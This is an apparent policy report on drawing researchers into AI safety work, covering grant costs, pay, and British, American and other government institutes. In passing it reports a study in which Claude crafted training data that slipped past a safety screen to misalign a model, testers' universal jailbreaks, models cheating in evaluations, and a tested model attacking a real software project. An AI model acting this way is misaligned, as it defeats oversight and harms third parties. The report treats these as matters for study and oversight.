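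Money is also only one reason researchers change direction. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists. Many had changed direction because their funding gave them some protected freedom to do so. Others had little choice, such as the malaria researchers whose institutions moved them to COVID-19. Coburn concludes that funders who want to redirect research probably need to offer flexible grants, longer-term security and support for collaboration as well as targeted money. The sample is small and comes from one field, but the conclusion fits Myers's finding that scientists go back to their earlier work when a grant ends.

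### What would it cost to redirect 300 scientists?

Suppose a government wanted 300 established scientists to move into AI safety. At Myers's estimate, the cost would be

300 × $4 million = $1.2 billion,

or $300 million a year over four years. That would add half as many people again to the roughly 600 technical researchers counted in 2025, and the annual cost would be more than half of the rough $550 million estimate for the whole field's spending.

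The sum could be too high for several reasons:

- The $4 million is a research budget. Much of it would pay for work the government wants anyway.
- The government could begin with people in the nearest subjects, such as computer security or statistics, who would need less persuasion than the average scientist.
- A biomedical laboratory that changes direction may need new equipment, and single items often cost over $100,000. A theorist needs much less.
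- Many researchers already find AI interesting or worrying, whereas the NIH was often trying to fill neglected subjects.

The figure could also be too low. Moving from cryptography to alignment is probably a much bigger change than moving from one monkey vaccine to another, and Myers's estimate doesn't show how fast the cost rises with distance. The effect fades, so keeping people in the field for eight years might mean paying twice. His data come from 2002 to 2009, when a dollar bought more. Experiments on large AI models also need far more computing power than most academic grants cover.

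The total would be $600 million if careful selection halved the cost, or $2.4 billion if every grant had to be renewed once at full price. Neither figure is a forecast, but even the higher one is small compared with what technology companies spend on AI infrastructure. For most of the scientists in Myers's study, the alternative to a targeted grant was an ordinary one, whereas many AI researchers can go to work for a company instead.

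### Pay, computers and access to models

In 2025 the standard pay scale for US federal employees stopped at $195,200, and federal hiring law gives agencies only limited ways to exceed it. UK AISI advertised technical posts at up to £145,000. Leading AI companies were offering safety researchers base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that share awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than seven times the top of the federal scale. The *New York Times* reported in summer 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Offers that large are very rare and do little to explain an ordinary safety researcher's choices, but the ordinary pay gap is still large enough to matter.

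Companies also have the computers and the models. Safety work took only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in the week it reported, but the total is so large that this may still be far more than a university group can get. Company researchers can also study a model before its release, examine its internal numbers and change how it is trained. Outsiders can usually only send a model questions and read its answers. They can download some models and study them in full, but seldom the most capable ones.

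A government researcher who earned $1 million but could examine only last year's models might still be less useful than one inside a company. A government that can't match company salaries may therefore do better to focus on getting access to current models.

Public work has other attractions. A government researcher can compare models from several companies, which company staff can rarely do, and doesn't work for an employer with a product to sell. Some posts give access to classified information about how criminals or foreign states use AI. The work can also affect policy directly, which was the main attraction for the experts interviewed about global environmental assessments.

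Scientists accept lower pay for work they prefer. Stern, in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), compared the job offers that individual biologists had received and found that employers who let them do and publish science offered about a quarter less. That discount would bring a $300,000 salary down to $225,000, which is fairly close to the top of the federal scale, but a package worth over $1 million would still be worth over $750,000. Public bodies therefore have a reasonable chance of recruiting academics and people early in their careers, but a poor chance of recruiting senior company staff who are still earning their shares.

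Some of those staff may become easier to recruit once they have sold their shares and no longer need the money. Secondment also avoids the problem, because the researcher keeps the old job, but a company employee who tests AI models for the state has an obvious conflict of interest. OSRD's contracts let scientists stay where they were, and the same model would suit university researchers today.

### Should funders wait for applications?

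AI safety funders mostly use open calls. They publish a list of subjects and wait for researchers to apply. *Industrializing a small field* calls this a "pull" approach and recommends the "push" approach that Vannevar Bush used, in which funders go directly to groups whose work is close to what they need. The aim is to move entire computer science research groups instead of recruiting individuals to small programmes.

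The post gives an example from cryptography. In 2010 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell published a paper on "covert adversaries", who are willing to cheat only if they probably won't get caught. People who study how to verify agreements on AI have since adopted the idea, because a company or country that secretly broke such an agreement might behave this way. Yet the post's writer found no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered Aumann or Lindell money to continue the work. Britain's Alignment Project does fund cryptographers, but the writer counted only one grant explicitly for verification.

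Fellowships, which train newcomers under experienced mentors, have a different bottleneck. The post summarises Boyd Kane's argument that fellowships reject over 95% of qualified applicants because there aren't enough mentors. Kane proposes bounties, which would pay people for results on stated problems without first finding each of them a supervisor. An established group that changes direction already has senior staff, so it also needs less mentoring than the same number of beginners.

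The NIH evidence supports part of this argument. If closeness to earlier work matters so much more than money, a funder should look for the groups whose work is already closest to the topic, not just advertise a larger sum. A direct offer also spares researchers the risk of writing a long proposal that isn't funded. But Myers studied competitions that anyone could enter, so the results don't show how well direct offers would have worked. Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing direct offers with open competitions for AI safety.

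Open calls also have the advantage of bringing in people and ideas that nobody thought to look for. A funder who approaches groups directly has to know in advance which skills will matter, and experts in alignment disagree about that. Open calls also give some protection against favouritism. OSRD came to concentrate its money in a few universities because it recruited directly among people who knew each other. A funder could approach groups directly to fill gaps it can name, such as verification, and use open calls for the rest. It would also have to offer more than one four-year grant, or many of the groups would probably go back to their old subjects.

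### Mathematicians who may be looking for other work

AI itself may be making some researchers easier to persuade to change what they work on. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, so the share might be higher now.

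Researchers who expect to leave their field lose less by changing subject. Myers's $4 million is therefore a poor guide to what it would take to recruit a worried 28-year-old, who might mainly want a secure three-year job and a good supervisor. Mathematicians also have some relevant skills. They can help define what a safe system would be, analyse how training changes a model, and prove that software does what its designers intended.

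The survey doesn't show that these people want to work on AI safety. They may prefer finance, teaching or a job at an AI company, and some may want nothing to do with the technology that upset their plans. People who felt strongly about AI may also have been more likely to respond. Switching fields early is hard too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* found that people who switched were less likely to finish their PhDs. Still, a government that offered a few hundred well-supervised posts in 2027 would probably get much stronger applicants from mathematics than it would have in 2025, though supervisors would be harder to find than applicants.

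### If AI does the research, who is still needed?

A government might spend years training researchers and then find that AI can do much of their work. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. If alignment research went the same way, progress would be limited mainly by computing power and access to the best models. In that case, a hundred researchers with both might get more done than a thousand without them, and a government would do better to spend its $1.2 billion on computers and access than on persuading 300 scientists to move.

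Some safety research already works like this. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. A person could have done the same work, but much more slowly.

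In that experiment, however, the researchers chose a question whose result they could test automatically. Mathematics has the same advantage. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such proofs. Alignment has no equivalent of a proof checker. If an AI system produces a new training method and reports that it makes models honest, someone has to decide whether the models have become honest or only learned to pass the test. Another AI system could help, but it might share the first one's faults.

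Epoch AI found weaknesses of this kind when it gave six recent models tasks from its own research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reports that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system meant to check research. Epoch AI mostly studies trends in AI, so its tasks differ from alignment research, and models have been improving fast enough that the result may soon be out of date.

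Better models would probably reduce the need for people to write code and run experiments long before they removed the need for people to judge the results. They might even increase the demand for expert reviewers, because a model that produced a thousand alignment papers a month would give them far more to check. Even if a model could judge such work well, governments would need an independent way to know it was trustworthy before they relied on it.

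AI could also make it easier for researchers to change fields. A cryptographer who once needed a year to learn the tools of machine learning can now ask a model to write most of the code and explain unfamiliar papers. Judgement is harder to acquire with AI's help, because it comes partly from having been wrong about similar results before. This is a reason for governments recruiting now to favour experienced researchers who are used to finding flaws in other people's work, including cryptographers and statisticians, over large numbers of people hired mainly to run experiments.

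## How have Britain and other countries drawn AI researchers into public work?

Britain began hiring experienced AI researchers into government in 2023, before any AI accident had made this urgent. It has since also tried paying researchers who stay in their own laboratories and building a research programme around a single technical idea.

### A research team inside government

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that would assess the risks of the most capable models. ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention the winter before, and in May scientists and executives had issued a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Ministers provided an initial £100 million and modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines.

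It helped that the organisers worked closely with the prime minister. Sunak's adviser on AI led the effort to set up the new body, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Its founding director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office and had led the strategy team of the government's COVID taskforce, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. They resembled Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, except that they already worked for the person who made the decision.

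In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* recalls that critics thought it might slow innovation or duplicate what companies were already doing. In February 2025 a later government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and dropped bias and free speech from its remit. It has no power to approve or ban models.

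The taskforce had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. By July 2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that then housed it. Including policy and operations staff, the institute grew "from dozens to hundreds" in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. The institute's technical staff would make up about a sixth of the 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount, though the two counts may define technical work differently.

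The AI Security Institute describes itself as "like a startup in the government". Its technical posts sit outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and the institute adds a pension contribution of about 29% of base salary. When it advertised for a Research Director, it said it would consider paying more than £145,000, asked for a commitment of only 12 months, and was open to secondments.

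That pay is still far below what leading AI companies offer, so the institute has to attract people in other ways. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Well-known leaders probably help it recruit younger researchers, who care a great deal about who supervises them. Staff also get early access to companies' models and priority on public computers worth more than £1.5 billion.

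UK AISI's budget is about £66 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI and puts its American equivalent's budget at $10 million. The British government had set aside £240 million for the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. In October 2026, after a series of AI incidents, it promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spends the extra money over the same four years, its average budget will rise to £90 million a year.

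UK AISI has worked under three prime ministers, which fits Downs's observation that the bodies governments create during an alarm usually outlast it. In July 2026 the latest, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* describes this as part of an effort to bring AI strategy to the centre of government. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, objected that reorganisations take time and money, and that this one split related work among three departments. Being near the prime minister helped the institute in 2023 and may help again, but it could also leave researchers more exposed when a prime minister loses interest.

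A start-up style can also fit poorly with public accountability. A parliamentary committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. In a letter to the director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that public institutions shouldn't treat Parliament this way.

### What has the institute achieved?

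By mid-2026 UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. It published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of results. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the findings. The models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking and security tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, but the older results are still useful as a baseline. The institute also provides Inspect, its evaluation software, for free, so other researchers don't have to build their own.

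The institute's effect on what companies do is harder to judge. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The AI minister, Narayan, also credited the institute with finding a large number of vulnerabilities in companies' models in a parliamentary answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

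Companies had their own reasons to strengthen these safeguards, and they employ their own testers. Nobody has compared them with similar companies whose models UK AISI didn't test, so it is unknown how much its testing contributed. It very likely helped, because a developer that receives a working jailbreak from the government has the evidence it needs to fix the fault and a good reason to do so. The testing can also do harm, as in July 2026, when a model under test attacked a real software project.

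Staff totals also don't show how many researchers have left, and an evaluation team loses much of its value if its best people return to industry after a year. The institute's management has changed often. Ilott moved to a more senior post in 2025, and an interim director arrived from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). These changes don't show that the researchers are unhappy, and it may matter more to them that Irving has stayed than that the director has changed.

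### Access that others can withdraw

UK AISI can test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees. In May 2024 a committee of MPs praised the team the institute had recruited but expressed "major concern" that it couldn't access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The institute later reached agreements with the main developers. In August 2026 Narayan said Britain was the only country besides the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

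Within weeks the institute had lost some of that access. Anthropic didn't give it Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining that only a set of American organisations could use the model. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American officials test new models before the British saw them (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). British officials played the matter down, and de Zoete told MPs that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

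In October the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident this would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Even when the institute has access to a model, it may not be able to look inside. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported in 2025 that testers had lacked direct access to training data and to weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The institute replies that its close work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models. That may be enough for some tests, but the lack of direct access is a more serious limitation when a model might have recognised the test.

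Voluntary access let the institute start work in 2023 without waiting for Parliament to pass a law, and companies may be more candid with scientists who can't fine them. Ministers say they will legislate if the arrangement stops protecting the public. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, was unimpressed by their promises in October 2026. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes her as saying there was "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

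The European Union's AI Act instead lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation and fine a company that refuses. A similar British law would make it harder for companies to back out. It wouldn't have settled the September dispute, though, because the objection came from the American government.

### Paying researchers who stay where they are

UK AISI expects its staff to spend at least three days a week in London, which rules out most of the world's academics. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers instead of hiring them. The fund was worth over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers in any discipline could apply for up to £1 million. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits,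 and private investors could back companies with commercial ideas. UK AISI's alignment team would advise on the projects.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the British fund, worth about $20 million, with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before. That category is much narrower than the foundation's AI safety work as a whole, but the British fund was a large addition to the funding within it.

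OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the fund and Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. They ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled over £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average grant was about £450,000, which might employ two researchers for two years after university overheads.

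UK AISI's call for applications sought newcomers to alignment, inviting people "who may have never considered this topic before". But the published totals don't separate newcomers from people who already worked on alignment, so they can't show how many researchers the funding brought into the field.

The largest grant, about $1.3 million, is only a third of the $4 million that Myers estimates it takes to redirect a biomedical scientist. The project still filled its first round. Some applicants may have valued the free computing more than extra cash.

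Later rounds matter too, because the effect of a single grant tends to fade. In February the government expected a second round that summer. By August UK AISI thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. A researcher deciding whether to leave an established subject would therefore have good reason to hesitate.

City AM also questioned whether a project that relies so heavily on companies can be independent. OpenAI's pledge is about a fifth of the total, and the advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and a scientist from Google DeepMind. The UK AISI chair, Ian Hogarth, defended the arrangement by calling alignment research "a global public good". The companies will benefit from the research, so it is fair that they help pay for it. The project has more than a dozen funders, so no single company can easily control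 it. A grant to develop a new method also creates less of a conflict of interest than a grant to judge the sponsor's own model.

The companies could still influence which questions seem worth asking, or stop paying when they dislike the answers. Britain is also becoming more dependent on them. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new public programme on AI and biological threats up to £200 million in model credits and access. That is more than the extra money the same budget gave UK AISI.

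People also move between public bodies and technology companies. After Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, another public research funder, Byrne asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and big technology companies. Strict rules would protect independence but make it harder to recruit from industry, where much of the expertise is.

### ARIA's single technical bet

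The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays for ambitious research that might well fail. It committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, about twice as much as the Alignment Project awarded. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted AI to prove that its work was safe before anyone relied on it.

Suppose an AI system is to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. People would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of things that must never happen, such as overloading a line. The AI would then propose a plan for running the grid, with a proof that the plan obeys those limits. A much simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. Some uses of AI would then have a proof checker, which alignment in general lacks. But the proof would protect people only to the extent that the model was accurate and the list of dangers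 complete.

An ARIA programme director starts with a published thesis, divides it into technical areas and invites teams to bid for each. The director then picks teams whose work fits together. For Safeguarded AI, one group would build the mathematical tools, another would develop AI that could use them, and others would try them on real problems. The start-up HASH, for instance, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to find out where such tools could help with the supply of medicines. ARIA also runs an online service where applicants can look for partners with the skills they lack. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, researchers propose projects that don't have to form one system.

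ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) offered £18 million to a single founding team that would lead the machine-learning work, but AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In an interview with ARIA (2025), he recalled concluding shortly before applications closed that he would probably choose nobody. He expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency's technology chief suggested stopping the competition immediately, and ARIA cancelled it.

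ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of applications, though it let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and his colleague Nora Ammann took over. Under the revised thesis of May 2026, set out in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, researchers are building free tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it meets its specification. The researchers will focus on cybersecurity first.

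ARIA was probably right to stop before awarding the £18 million. A conventional committee might have gone ahead because it had promised the money, and the winners could have spent years developing something that companies were about to sell. But teams that had prepared bids lost their work, and one person's forecast had shaped the original plan. Other governments planning AI research also risk having a sensible four-year programme go out of date after a year.

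The new goal also differs from the old one. More secure software would limit the damage a hostile or misaligned AI agent could do, which is the kind of resilience Kapoor and colleagues want, but it would do much less to make a general-purpose model honest.

### China, Canada and Singapore

China's government has more direct ways to move researchers. Its five-year plans name priority technologies, and ministries then fund them through national programmes, state laboratories and universities. But in 2025, China presented a network of existing institutions as its counterpart to UK AISI, rather than creating one large new employer. The network, called the China AI Safety and Development Association, includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

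The share of Chinese research that goes to AI safety is hard to isolate. Some institutions that study AI safety also build advanced models, and the Chinese word for safety also means security, so official programmes can include censorship and data protection alongside alignment. Researchers have little independent funding, so they depend on the state to make safety a priority, and a government that can easily direct scientists may still direct most of them to make AI more powerful.

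In 2024, Canada gave its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of UK AISI's annual budget. Much of the research goes through CIFAR, which supports university scientists. CIFAR joined Britain's Alignment Project and funded four Canadian teams, which draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each team gets C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, as well as computing and expert help. By joining the British project, Canada avoided setting up a separate grant programme for a handful of teams, but a one-year grant gives researchers little reason to change careers.

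In 2024 Singapore made an existing laboratory, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its national AI safety institute. It had founded the centre two years earlier with S$50 million for a wider range of work on trustworthy technology. Singapore therefore did not have to recruit a whole new team, but giving an existing centre a new role adds few researchers to the field unless the government also pays it to hire them.

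## Why has the US government's AI safety effort stayed small?

Most of the leading AI companies are American, but the US government has far fewer people testing their models than Britain does. The main testing body, a centre in the Commerce Department, had just over 20 staff in 2025. It has since lost some of them, and three different people ran it between April and July 2026. Federal rules slow the hiring of experts, but the centre's budget explains more of the gap, and senior officials could have raised that budget without a new law.

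### One centre, three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national security and foreign AI. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

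The centre's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Staff also look for hidden backdoors in foreign models. The mandate doesn't mention alignment, though the centre has published work on models that cheat in evaluations. It also requires the centre to guard American companies, including those whose models it tests, against burdensome foreign regulation.

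In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* gives the Commerce Department's account, which is that it chose someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork, but this doesn't explain why the department changed its mind.

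His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, also became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

If the *Post* is right about Burns, his removal will make other recruits hesitate. Most people who have studied frontier models closely did so at an AI company, and few will give up a job there if they could lose the new one within a week because of who they used to work for. The worry about loyalty is understandable, however. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes similar complaints about Biden's advisers, some of whom had ties to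 a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor. A government can address this by keeping officials out of decisions about their former employers, which does much less harm than turning away everyone with experience.

The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The newest assessment on its website covers GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

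The administration has kept its wider testing plans secret. Trump's order on voluntary testing, signed on 2 June, asks companies to submit advanced models up to 30 days before they release them to other partners. The White House finished a framework for this testing on time but didn't disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. It later withheld key documents from a non-profit that had sued for them, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

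Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could be useful to a criminal. It's harder to see why the testing procedure should be secret. Researchers outside government can't check or build on tests they haven't seen.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen?

Published figures for the centre's budget disagree because they count different things. AP gives $10 million a year, which is what Congress provided for fiscal year 2026. The think tank IFP, the Institute for Progress, adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covers two years, so

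$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million a year.

The lower figure is a better guide to what the centre can count on, because the loan runs out. AP puts $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Even $15 million would be less than a fifth.

IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computers. So a staff of slightly over 20 is about what that money would support, even if the centre could hire instantly.

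IFP also estimated what a bigger centre would cost. For $26 million a year it could run basic tests and write basic standards. For $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, it could do everything the administration asked of it in the AI Action Plan, a strategy published in July 2025. The largest item in the $84 million budget is $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards. Another $13.7 million would pay for running the tests and following developments in the field.

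These estimates are based partly on conversations with people at evaluation organisations, who may be inclined to think evaluation deserves more money. IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. That figure is less useful than the $84 million estimate, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a bigger budget.

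For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration requested $27 million. This included an $11 million base and $16 million to test frontier models faster, evaluate Chinese models and assess AI progress at home and abroad. In November, AP was still reporting $10 million.

Another proposal, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, for instance by paying for fellowships. Its sponsors reintroduced it in the current Congress after an earlier one didn't pass it, and they will have to start again if it isn't law when this Congress ends in January 2027. Company donations would also raise the same concern about independence that critics have about Britain's Alignment Project.

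Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants a law that would make the centre a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder for the next commerce secretary to rename it or change its purpose. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre. There are much larger plans as well, including one for a national AI laboratory.

The administration could increase CAISI's budget without waiting for any of this. About 70% of NIST's main research account, worth roughly $1.1 billion, is flexible. Moving 1% of the account to CAISI would more than double its regular budget, though other NIST laboratories would lose that money.

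CAISI is only part of the federal effort. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), found relevant teams at the Energy Department's national laboratories, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which has a programme to assess the security of battlefield AI. Much of this work is secret, so outsiders can't calculate total spending, but it is probably well over $10 million. However, the defence and intelligence teams exist mainly to protect the government's own systems and have little reason to tell the public whether a commercial model is safe.

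### Would the centre do better inside the White House?

In October 2026 The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. A new Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence is now also involved in those decisions.

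A month later, two former officials told AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings will be changed or withheld when they are awkward for the president or the industry. Suppose testers find that a new American model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, in the same week that its developer is due to announce a large factory with the president. An official who reports to the president's staff has very little protection from pressure to delay that finding, less than a NIST scientist with a fixed publication date would have.

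Supporters of moving closer argue that a test is useful only if someone with power acts on the result. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at hacking than earlier ones. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly put together a task force, and weeks later the agency that defends critical infrastructure still couldn't use Anthropic's model. Testers who saw the president's advisers every day might have got them to prepare sooner. Supporters also expect the move to bring prominence and perhaps money. They can point to Britain, where the prime minister's interest got a research team started within months.

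But the British institute published its results while it was close to the prime minister, so access to a president doesn't require an institute to stop publishing. Two White House officials have helped run CAISSI since about April, with no visible gain in its budget. Federal budgets move slowly, so six months is too short to judge the effect on its budget, but the loss of published research has already happened.

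Companies may also become less willing to volunteer bad news about their models to CAISSI, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which temporarily restricted Anthropic's exports in June after a dispute involving the Pentagon. This would matter less if independent evaluators could replace government testing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role is left for the government when companies are hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit what those evaluators see or stop using them. A government can at least try to insist on testing, though CAISSI's agreements are also voluntary.

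### Five billion dollars for science with AI

The same administration has committed a lot of money to a different AI programme. In November 2025 it announced the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. In July 2026 Kratsios told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money is for research awards, data and facilities. Nearly 300 projects have won funding, in fields from biotechnology to nuclear energy (Riddle, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*).

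One winner is Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist. In January he learned that the federal programme funding a grant he hoped to renew was ending. He then applied to Genesis. His laboratory was already developing AI to design synthetic genomes, so he could base his proposal on that work.

Myers's findings suggest that this is a quick way to fill a programme, since Isaacs hardly had to change subject. He had also just lost other funding, which gave him another reason to apply. But the government risks paying for much the same research under a new heading, so 300 grants don't mean that 300 researchers have changed subject.

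The $5 billion for Genesis is being taken from other research at the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. When lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed National Science Foundation grants, he said he didn't know the details. Thousands of scientists have objected to a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which proposals to fund. Kratsios defends the change by saying that too few proposals now aim at anything groundbreaking.

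He has compared Genesis to Vannevar Bush's plans for American science after the Second World War. The historian Patrick McCray, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Riddle that Bush and Roosevelt wanted science to improve health and well-being, whereas Genesis is about economic competitiveness. McCray thinks the research it funds is worthwhile but that the plan neglects large areas, including much of social science. Bush won support in 1940 partly by promising to add to the military's existing research, but Genesis takes its budget from other scientists.

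Genesis's programme total of $5 billion is 500 times CAISI's yearly allocation. Spread over ten years, it would still be 50 times as much per year. Some gap is reasonable, because laboratories and scientific data cost far more than a team of model testers.

Still, the two programmes give some idea of what attracts public money. Genesis is promoted as a way to get new medicines, new industries and a lead over China, and it gives grants to laboratories. CAISSI mostly produces warnings, which are probably hard to win votes with. Even the increase requested for CAISSI is justified by competition with China. Advocates of alignment research might therefore win more support in Washington by describing it as a way to make American AI secure. However, this evidence comes from one administration with strong views, and another might choose differently.

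### The three main hiring routes

More funding wouldn't solve every problem. LawAI studied how the government could bring in outside AI experts for a few days or months during an emergency, and judged three legal routes the most promising.

| Route | Who can come | Main limits | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | No one from a for-profit company; the lender can end the loan at any time | The agency and the lender agree how to split the cost |
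| Expert or consultant | Anyone | Can't do the work of regular staff or fill in during shortages | Up to about $163,000 a year in 2025; an expert may waive it and keep an outside salary |
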